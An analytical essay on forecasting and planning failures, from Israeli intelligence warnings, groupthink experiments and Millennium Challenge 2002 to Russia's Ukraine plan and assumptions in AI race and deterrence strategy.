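A country that only lowers its threshold for raising an alarm gets fifteen times as many false alarms and soon starts ignoring them, as Israel's experience in May 1973 suggests. Betts's critics think that organisations can also improve the evidence. Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind* (2007), counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot of 11 September 2001, and attributed the missed chances to how the agencies shared information and rewarded their staff. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop. He found that governments acted when warnings were specific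 and leaders were receptive, and that general strategic warnings seldom led them to act. By that standard, the devil's advocate's papers of September 2023 were too general to be of much use.

Forecasting experiments also support the critics. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2014) ran part of a two-year tournament in which volunteers predicted political events around the world. They randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. About an hour's training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and teams did better than individuals. But the volunteers answered many questions and soon learned the results, while an analyst may see only one surprise attack in a career. Few of the questions involved an enemy trying to deceive the forecasters.

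Betts is probably right that no arrangement can remove surprise, but the harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. The better analysts in the table would still raise about two false alarms a year. A country cannot call up its reservists that often, but it can send out more reconnaissance or assign five people to investigate a captured plan. In 1973 Zeira left listening equipment off, and in 2023 nobody checked systematically whether Hamas was carrying out Jericho Wall. Turning on the equipment or checking the plan would not have required anyone to accept that war was coming. The equipment might have been discovered, and the analysts had other work, but these drawbacks were much smaller than those of mobilising.

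The question of which institution should warn Israel of war is open again, and the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) discusses whether the responsibility should stay where it is. The United States also tried to build devil's advocacy into its intelligence after the 1973 war, an effort that Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls largely unknown.

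### Experiments on groupthink

Psychologists have found it hard to test Janis's theory, because it links some two dozen variables and his cases involved real fear and power. Matie Flowers (1977) gave forty small teams a crisis to solve under leaders she had trained to be either open or domineering. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. How well the members knew one another made no difference, although Janis had put cohesion at the centre of his theory.

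Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) came closer to Janis's account. They asked groups of three to solve a production problem, and made some groups feel closely knit and some feel that failure would embarrass them. Groups made to feel both did worst. In a further experiment, giving groups an excuse for failure in advance reduced the harm. This suggests that the members were protecting the group's good opinion of itself, which is only part of what Janis proposed.

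Won-Woo Park reviewed the research on groupthink in 1990 and found only sixteen empirical studies, which together gave the theory partial support. A decade later he measured all of its variables in 64 groups of four students and confirmed only a small minority of the links Janis had predicted. The experiments support a more modest claim, that a leader who states a preference early narrows the discussion, as Shalev and Zeira did with their analysts.

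### Experiments on assigned and real dissent

The evidence on devil's advocacy is better. In a typical experiment, students or managers receive a business problem and an expert's recommendation. Some get only the recommendation, and others also get a critique by a devil's advocate. A third method, dialectical inquiry, gives them a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions, rather as Project Solarium did. Charles Schwenk (1990) found in a meta-analysis of such studies that people who read the devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than those who had only the expert's advice, while the benefit of dialectical inquiry was less clear. A single unchallenged expert is a low standard to beat, though it is close to what Israel's ministers had in 1973.

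David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) had 120 business students work in groups using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary consensus. The two forms of organised dissent led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that an assigned critic can replace a real one. In an experiment with Julianne Kwan (1987), she showed people strings of letters with a word in capitals, such as NOW, and told them that either a majority or just one person had read it backwards, as WON. Those told of a majority copied the backward reading, while those told of one person read in every direction and found more words overall. The dissenter made them search more widely without persuading them.

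In 2001 Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one assigned to argue for a view the group knew he held. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thoughts and solutions than any devil's advocate. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for what they already believed. These were short sessions with students, and the researchers counted ideas rather than correct decisions.

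Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make correct decisions. They asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never chose the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did so more often, even when every member was wrong at first, because they shared more of what they knew. Israeli intelligence had a similar problem in 2023, when different people knew about Hamas's plan, its training, the activity at the fence and its political motives.

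The members of Nemeth's groups were equals who had to decide together. The analyst, the sergeant and the sentries of 2023 were sincere dissenters with specific evidence, but a colonel could end the discussion by himself. Nemeth's results are a reason to prefer the warnings of sincere dissenters to those of an assigned critic, though they do not show how to make a superior consider those warnings.

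Assigned critics have a further handicap in any organisation, including AI companies that employ red teams. Objecting is their job, so the mere fact that they object is weak evidence of danger. Suppose the chance of an attack next month is 1 per cent. If an analyst objects in 2 per cent of quiet months and in 40 per cent of the months before an attack, her objection alone should raise a commander's estimate to about 17 per cent. If a devil's advocate objects nine times out of ten whether or not an attack is coming, his objection leaves the estimate at 1 per cent, and only the content of his argument can change the commander's mind. The weight that the Israeli unit's warnings of September 2023 deserved therefore depends partly on how often it had warned about Hamas before, and the army has not published that record.

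## Short-war plans from Iraq to Ukraine, 1999–2023

Israel's analysts missed attacks that others were preparing. The United States in 2003 and Russia in 2022 chose when to attack and still misjudged what would happen next. Each government expected the country it invaded to be under control within weeks, and neither had a serious alternative plan.

### Desert Crossing

When American aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country afterwards. Its commander, General Anthony Zinni, noticed this after the bombing and asked other parts of the government to help him think it through in a war game called Desert Crossing (Strother 2006, *Post-Saddam Iraq*). The Hoover Institution dates the main seminar to 28–30 June 1999. More than seventy people took part,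 from bodies including the State and Defense departments, the National Security Council and the CIA.

CENTCOM officers presented a draft plan, and the participants discussed its phases and risks. This was closer to a tabletop exercise than to a contest between two sides, so it was a weak test of how an enemy might beat the plan. It was better suited to finding problems that no single department was responsible for.

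The participants expected that once Saddam fell, rival groups would compete for power, society would split along religious and ethnic lines, and aggressive neighbours would cause trouble. Some foresaw a "period of widespread bloodshed" as factions killed their enemies. They thought a democratic government was not feasible, but that a pluralist one including nationalist leaders might be. They also doubted that securing the borders and restoring order would be enough if Iraqis saw their new government as a tool of outsiders. They concluded all this even though Zinni's plan provided 400,000 troops.

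Most of these warnings came true after 2003, but they were so general that a well-informed person could have given similar ones about the fall of many dictators. The more useful finding was that nobody in Washington was responsible for rebuilding Iraq. Zinni asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and others to write parts of a reconstruction plan, and they refused.

Zinni retired in 2000. In 2004, as a prominent opponent of the war, he said that he had telephoned CENTCOM once war looked likely and told the staff to "dust off" Desert Crossing, and that they had never heard of it. General Victor Renuart, CENTCOM's director of operations before the invasion, said in Thomas Ricks's book *Fiasco* (2006) that the planners had considered the study and rejected it because it called for a heavier force than they wanted. Both men may be right about different members of a large staff.

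Zinni's successor, General Tommy Franks, at first planned for nearly as many troops as Zinni had, but the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, pressed for far fewer. According to the Middle East Forum's review of *Cobra II*, a history of the invasion, Rumsfeld suggested 125,000. The table shows the competing figures as soldiers per 1,000 Iraqis, for a population of 25 million.

| Estimate | Troops | Soldiers per 1,000 Iraqis |
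|---|---|---|
| Ratio from Bosnia and Kosovo | 500,000 | 20 |
| Zinni's plan | 400,000 | 16 |
| Franks's first version | 385,000 | 15 |
| Franks's maximum for the end of combat, 2002 | 250,000 | 10 |
| Force that Rumsfeld approved | 160,000 | 6 |
| Rumsfeld's early suggestion | 125,000 | 5 |

The ratio from the Balkans is a rough guide, because the number of troops needed depends on terrain, neighbouring countries and how many people resist. But the army could put no more than about 15,000 soldiers on security duty in Baghdad, a city of 6.2 million, or 2.4 for every 1,000 people.

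### What the planners of 2003 assumed

The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq thought about the aftermath. RAND's *After Saddam*, a study for the US Army, shows that General Tommy Franks told President George W. Bush in December 2001 that the phase after the fighting would last "years, not months". In August 2002 Franks warned of "catastrophic success", an Iraqi collapse so fast that lawlessness would follow.

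Senior officials assumed that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, that the country would be stable, and that its ministries would keep working. Nobody prepared for these assumptions to be wrong. CENTCOM's planners counted on surrendering Iraqi divisions to help keep order. In February 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress it was "hard to conceive" that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war.

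That same month, a red team led by Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson came close to predicting what would happen. The team worked for the headquarters that commanded the ground forces and took part in wargames that tested the finished invasion plan. By mid-February some of the staff had concluded that the campaign would break every means the regime used to control Iraq. They expected a dangerous period to follow, in which terrorists might enter the country, crime would rise, and any weapons of mass destruction might disappear. They wanted the plan to cover the borders and identify which sites to guard at once.

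The staff took this warning to the ground commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan. He kept the combat plan because he considered the Iraqi army the more immediate threat and did not have enough troops to fight it and prepare for the aftermath at the same time. Nobody on the staff was willing to raise the matter again. The warning did lead McKiernan to agree to a follow-on plan for the aftermath, Eclipse II. Its final draft, dated 12 April, three days after American troops took Baghdad, still assumed that Iraqi officials would run local services.

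McKiernan's choice was reasonable for a general who had a fixed number of troops and a month to go. Franks and Rumsfeld could have sent him more, but when American forces entered Baghdad they stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements. The staffs below them had planned on the force continuing to grow, and nobody asked those staffs what the change would do. RAND concludes that the failure came from assumptions that planners never challenged, not from a lack of planning.

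### Millennium Challenge 2002

While CENTCOM was drafting its plan in the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command held the most expensive wargame in American history, Millennium Challenge 2002. Congress had ordered it, and the command spent two years and about $250 million on it. Some 13,500 service members took part at nine training grounds and 17 simulation sites from 24 July to 15 August, while 42 linked computer models tracked the simulated war. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly by combining better information with every kind of national power.

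*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is the fullest account of the exercise and draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The scenario was set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350, playing the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a Red team of 90, playing a Gulf state that resembled Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked Van Riper for being "devious" and said beforehand that Red could win.

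Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming and decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier instead of radio, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights. When the American carrier group was in range, Red fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the warships. The attack, which Van Riper said took five or ten minutes, overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier and five amphibious ships.

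Real paratroopers and marines were waiting at their bases for the landings that came next, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the fleet. In a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper described what happened. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience had assessed the damage from the simulation, but the controllers then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had reached that number by working backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

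The controllers had already forbidden Red to start any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning. They rewrote this rule on 28 July and again on 29 July, when the version for land forces let Blue, but not Red, start a fight at night. That day the exercise director also began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. Red had to turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and it could not fire on Blue's transport aircraft. Six days into the game, Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

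The controllers then went further in scripting the exercise. On 5 August Blue found itself too weak to take four disputed islands, so they told Red's garrisons on two of them to surrender. Blue also could not find the Red commander. The controllers supplied his position every day until a raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August. Blue's missile defences did well, but Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than the navy would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

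Van Riper was angry, but he carefully rated how much each restriction affected the experiment and called several of them minor. His main complaint was that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win.

### The organisers' reply

Kernan acknowledged the sinking at a press conference that September but argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours and the troops for about 17 days, because the services needed them for real operations. If Red had used chemical weapons on the landing area, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither.

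He also gave two reasons to doubt Red's victory. First, the live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes off the American coast, and the computers had copied their positions into the simulated Gulf. That put the fleet within sight of Red's shore, whereas the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. Second, the technicians had switched off some of the ships' self-defence systems because the systems kept shooting at simulated airliners and merchant vessels.

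If Kernan was right, the sinking of 19 ships is poor evidence of what would happen to a real fleet. But these flaws did not justify what followed. Kernan could have restored the ships, let the live landings go ahead for training, and then rerun the attack on computers with the fleet in its proper place and Red free to act. He said himself that a simulation can be stopped and run again. Instead, the simulated war had to fit the 36-hour window for the aircraft, and Red had to keep to that schedule.

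The organisers gave three different reasons for not letting Red use its chemical weapons. Kernan's reason concerned the landing area. The exercise director had told Van Riper at the time that using them did not fit the character he was playing. The controllers later said that Blue's response would need a higher security classification than the game had.

Kernan denied that anyone had settled the result in advance. He put forward only two of the four main concepts for adoption and said that another, "effects-based operations", was not ready. But the experiment's analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept of rapid decisive operations, and did not include rejecting it.

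Joint Forces Command eventually conceded most of Van Riper's case. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, it acknowledged that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". The public did not see that report for most of a decade. Van Riper's own report came out only in 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones requested it. Jones notes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the official report described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

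Commentators, including the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), soon compared the refloated ships in Millennium Challenge 2002 with those in Japan's wargame before Midway. The American case is much better documented than the Japanese one, which rests on one unreliable witness. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) report that teachers use the American game as an example of how not to run a wargame. Anderson had been on its Red team.

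It is less clear that the game predicted the war in Iraq, as Jones suggests it did. The 2003 invasion resembled Blue's concept more than Red's attack, since Iraq sank no American warships and major combat lasted about three weeks. The Americans did not face an enemy who used simple weapons and avoided American strengths until the insurgency, which the game did not simulate. Bell, who lost the fleet in the game, thought he had learned a great deal from it. He later set up about twenty red teams in his commands in Europe and Korea.

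### Russia's ten-day plan

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Much of what outsiders know about the invasion plan comes from orders that Ukrainian troops captured and from Ukrainian staff records. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) used both in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, and Euromaidan Press points out that much of the study's source material is still secret, so outsiders can't fully check it.

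Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days, then occupy the country and annex it by August 2022, according to a study summarized by Odessa Journal. Missiles and aircraft would hit military targets first. Columns would move quickly on Kyiv while feints kept Ukrainian troops elsewhere. The security services would kill Ukraine's political leaders, and special forces and airborne troops would seize the parliament, the central bank, airfields and power stations. According to the study, as quoted in RUSI's *Russia's vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022), the campaign would spare power stations and railways, which the occupiers would need. The planners had also sorted Ukrainians into those to kill, those to frighten and those who might cooperate.

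Russia's invasion plan made sense only if few Ukrainians fought. According to Babel's *Russia planned only one military operation during the invasion*, the Russians relied almost entirely on operations other than fighting. They tried at first to avoid battle by bypassing and isolating Ukrainian units, and expected the shock of the rocket strikes to persuade people not to resist. The strikes suppressed Ukraine's air defences in the south, but elsewhere the defenders restored them within hours or a day.

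Few people could have questioned these assumptions. The Insider, citing the same study, reports that even deputy chiefs of Russia's General Staff learned of the plan only days before the invasion. The secrecy worked as a deception, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that Russian soldiers outnumbered Ukrainians twelve to one north of Kyiv. But it also left the troops unready to carry out the plan and gave officers who knew about fuel, roads and radios no time to find its faults. The study's most serious criticism is that the planners had no fallback if speed failed.

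Secrecy does not always have this effect. At first, only one officer below brigadier general at the American ground headquarters had access to CENTCOM's 2002 plan for Iraq, but a larger group gained access that October, which left time for Peterson's red team to test it. Russia left almost no time between telling its staff about the plan for Ukraine and ordering the invasion. A wargame would probably not have saved the plan unless somebody had been free to play Ukrainians who fought back. President Vladimir Putin had based the invasion on the belief that they would not. Russian forces left the Kyiv region after about five weeks.

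### The experts who agreed with Moscow

Jack Watling, who co-wrote the RUSI study, recalled in The Spectator that a week before the invasion the American government was certain Russia would take Kyiv within 72 hours, and that Putin's administration agreed. Officials in Paris and Berlin thought the Russians were only posturing. Ukraine's own government expected political unrest and then a limited attack in the eastern Donbas. Watling wrote that he was wrong too, having expected Ukrainian troops in the Donbas to run short of ammunition and withdraw after about ten days.

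Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien studied the failure to predict how the war in Ukraine would go in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. They observe that experts foresaw the attack but were "wildly at variance with reality" about the two armies, and that their certainty was as remarkable as their error. They say that, among other mistakes, experts put too much faith in Russia's military modernisation and expected Russia to control the air and Ukraine to lose quickly. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* lists RAND, The Economist, Foreign Affairs and The New York Times among those that published such forecasts. The press and others went on quoting many of the same analysts.

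Governments acted on the forecast, and Cohen and O'Brien argue that it made them slow to send Ukraine the weapons it needed. Suppose an official in January 2022 was deciding whether to send heavy artillery. If Ukraine had a 5 per cent chance of lasting long enough to use it, the guns would probably have ended up in Russian hands. If the chance was 40 per cent, sending them might have been the best use of them. Analysts giving either estimate would have expected Ukraine to lose, but their advice would have been very different.

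Specialists on the Russian army defended themselves. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) accepts that the army did much worse than most of them had expected, but warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian power and looks first to Moscow's political misjudgements for an explanation. This defence is partly fair. Analysts had studied how the army would fight if its commanders followed their doctrine, and Putin sent it into Ukraine as if it would hardly have to fight. But that does not excuse the analysts for sharing Moscow's low opinion of the Ukrainians.

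The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. Watling's list supports this, because most of the people on it who disagreed with Washington were wrong in some other way. But if wars are that hard to predict, the experts had even less excuse for being certain.

### The games before the 2023 counteroffensive

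American and Ukrainian officers had some success with wargames in the summer of 2022. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted a large offensive in the south. The New York Times reported in September that officers had concluded from a wargame that a broad attack there would probably fail with heavy losses. Ukraine instead launched a narrower attack towards Kherson and a second near Kharkiv, where Russia had few troops and Ukraine retook a large area within days.

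American, British and Ukrainian officers worked together again to plan a campaign for 2023, playing eight major tabletop games. The Washington Post reconstructed the planning in December 2023 from interviews with officials in Ukraine, the United States and Europe. The officers concluded that in the best case Ukrainian forces could reach the Sea of Azov and cut off the Russian troops in the south within 60 to 90 days. American intelligence agencies gave the offensive only an even chance of success.

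The allies disagreed about how to carry out the plan. The Americans wanted one concentrated attack in the south, beginning in mid-April, before Russia could strengthen its lines. Ukraine's commanders said they needed more weapons and training first, and wanted to attack in three places to stretch the Russian army. The offensive began in early June on three axes.

Ukraine's 47th Brigade was supposed to reach the village of Robotyne within a day, but it took about twelve weeks. Mines stopped the armoured columns, and helicopters, drones and artillery destroyed the vehicles. After four days the Ukrainian command gave up large mechanised attacks and sent infantry forward on foot in small groups. In November, after his army had advanced 17 kilometres in five months, the commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told The Economist that the war had reached a stalemate.

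American officials blamed the delay and the division of forces, while Ukrainian officials blamed the war games. One senior Ukrainian officer told the Post that methods like these no longer worked on a battlefield full of drones. The attackers also lacked the air power that American forces normally have. The public evidence cannot settle the dispute, because the participants have not released the games' rules or data and nobody tried the single thrust in April. People remember the estimate of "sixty to ninety days", but it was a best case. By June, Ukraine was no longer planning the attack that the estimate was based on, and Russia had spent two more months building its defences.

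## What AI strategies have assumed about the future, 2023–2026

Ukraine's allies learned within five months that their 2023 campaign plan had failed. People who plan for advanced AI may wait years to learn whether they were right, and some of their assumptions concern systems that nobody has built. Governments and AI developers have still acted on guesses about how quickly AI would improve and what the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field that matters) would gain. Developers have also counted on being able to read their models' reasoning.

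### How fast AI would improve

Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters have since shortened their timelines a great deal, but they have still mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

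*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

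Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's, and several were still far too low.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Models reliably finish tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
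| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

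Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that scores would rise in too straight a line. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent on a test and its successor scores 10 per cent six months later. Adding five points every six months gives 20 per cent after another year, while doubling the score every six months gives 40. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

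Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, close to the actual 40.7. Todd had expected only 32 per cent for the end of 2026, so some of the error was particular to him and his fellow panellists. But the survey Epoch examined was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

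The misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. The same few models produced the gains in mathematics, programming and revenue, so a forecaster who misjudged the underlying trend would have been wrong about all three. And forecasters who expected little effect on national output or employment by now were right. Forecasters underestimated the models' abilities more than their effect on the economy.

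Most of the military planners who were wrong had expected success to come too easily. Russia's staff allowed ten days for Ukraine, and American officials in 2003 expected Iraq's ministries to keep working. Both were predicting how well their own plans would go. Most of the people Todd scored were predicting something that other people were building. They resemble the French staff of 1938, who thought an attacker would need at least two weeks to reach the Meuse. A government that prepared its rules and defences at the pace superforecasters expected would have had much less time than it thought, as the French did at Sedan.

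AI company leaders are closer to the planners of an offensive, since they were forecasting their own work. They did lean towards optimism, though their error was small by military standards. But these forecasts were about capability and revenue. Todd did not score forecasts about whether the methods for controlling AI will keep up, which is closer to the question that war planners got wrong.

### The prize for arriving first

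A government that expects superintelligence soon has more reason to worry about who builds it. Those who want the United States to race usually assume the winner will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could resist it. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also thought that every month of lead would matter for safety, because a country well ahead could slow down to make its systems safe.

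The argument depends on AI doing AI research, because progress speeds up and a small lead grows once models can improve their successors. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. Suppose progress becomes ten times faster once a country's AI can take over the research. A country six months ahead would then make five years of progress, at the old rate, before its rival reached the same point. If the rival stole the leader's models and caught up within a month, the leader would gain at most ten months of progress.

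American policy has partly followed this belief. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. President Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has cited the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. But it has also loosened export controls at times, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if it were wholly convinced that computing power would decide who ruled the world.

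### The deterrence proposal

The most careful paper to assume that AI could give one country a decisive advantage argues against racing for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this advantage a "strategic monopoly" on power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang now runs AI at Meta. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and that a country that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

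Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival pull far ahead in AI. If China saw the United States about to do so, it could attack the computers that train the models, first by hacking, then by sabotaging cables and power supplies, and as a last resort with missiles. The United States could do the same to China. Each side should therefore expect its own sprint to fail. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project, meant to make such attacks irrelevant, would invite them. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it is already the default, and that governments should make it more stable so that both countries can develop AI slowly.

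The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* requires no trust between the two governments, and it gives them a reason to stop a rival's project even if the danger is that the rival will lose control of its own AI. The paper's historical examples are less helpful, because they are attacks that nobody carried out. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

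In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument that deterrence will work into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through attacks at 60 per cent. If it does, he puts the chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war at 60 per cent. The chance that all three claims hold is about 25 per cent. It would be 51 per cent if each claim had an 80 per cent chance, and about 12 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance. Even a reader who finds each claim likely should therefore be unsure that deterrence will work.

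The lack of a clear trigger is a serious weakness. A nuclear strike is a single event, whereas a country can add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that ambiguity can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but it is still more cautious than if NATO countries never fired.

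Deterrence of this kind also depends on each side being able to see and reach the other's projects. Delaney points out that making it work would mean putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not giving them the strongest possible security. No government is likely to leave its most valuable technology exposed on purpose. But secrecy would undo the threat, much as SIOP-62's rigidity did little to deter Khrushchev because the plan was secret.

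### Critics who see a self-fulfilling race

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. He makes his case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of its missiles. It could not rehearse either operation under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. Fearon concludes that even a country made vastly richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more about small groups using AI to make biological weapons.

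Karl Mueller of RAND adds in the same collection that the truth about the prize may matter less than what leaders believe about it. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain the power to disarm it might still attack to prevent that. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, measures meant to be useful whoever develops AGI first.

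A simple example shows how much depends on the belief. Suppose the present balance is worth 50 to each of two countries, and that in a race the winner and loser divide 100 between them. If one country races alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both countries lose 100. If both race, either may win, but the chance of losing control rises to 30 per cent because they cut more corners. The table gives one country's average result.

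| | Winner gets 100, loser 0 | Winner gets 55, loser 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 39.5 |
| Only its rival races | −10 | 30.5 |
| Both race | 5 | 5 |

If the winner gets everything, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each ends up with 5 instead of 50. If the winner gets only a little more than the loser, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The danger is the same in both columns, so two governments that wrongly believed the left-hand column applied would create a race that neither had reason to want. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because a country that held back when the winner would get everything, while its rival raced, would end up with −10.

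Fear of disaster can also stop the race. In the left-hand column, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does if a country counts losing control as a loss of more than 400, as it surely would if that meant human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses more formal game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, and that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding the accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

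Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that leaders might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the comparison with nuclear stalemate is misleading because the first-mover advantage in AI is large enough to reward a country for launching an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival does.

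Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are both racing. At least in public, China does not clearly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If American leaders act on that story, China may decide that it has to race. The public record cannot settle what China is doing in secret, though, and Mueller suggests that Beijing may instead be content to let the Americans get there first, copy them, and put the technology to better use.

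Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make AI safe afterwards. The plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm, and that it would choose to use its lead to make AI safe. Like Schlieffen's memorandum, the plan is much more detailed about reaching the first objective than about what comes next.

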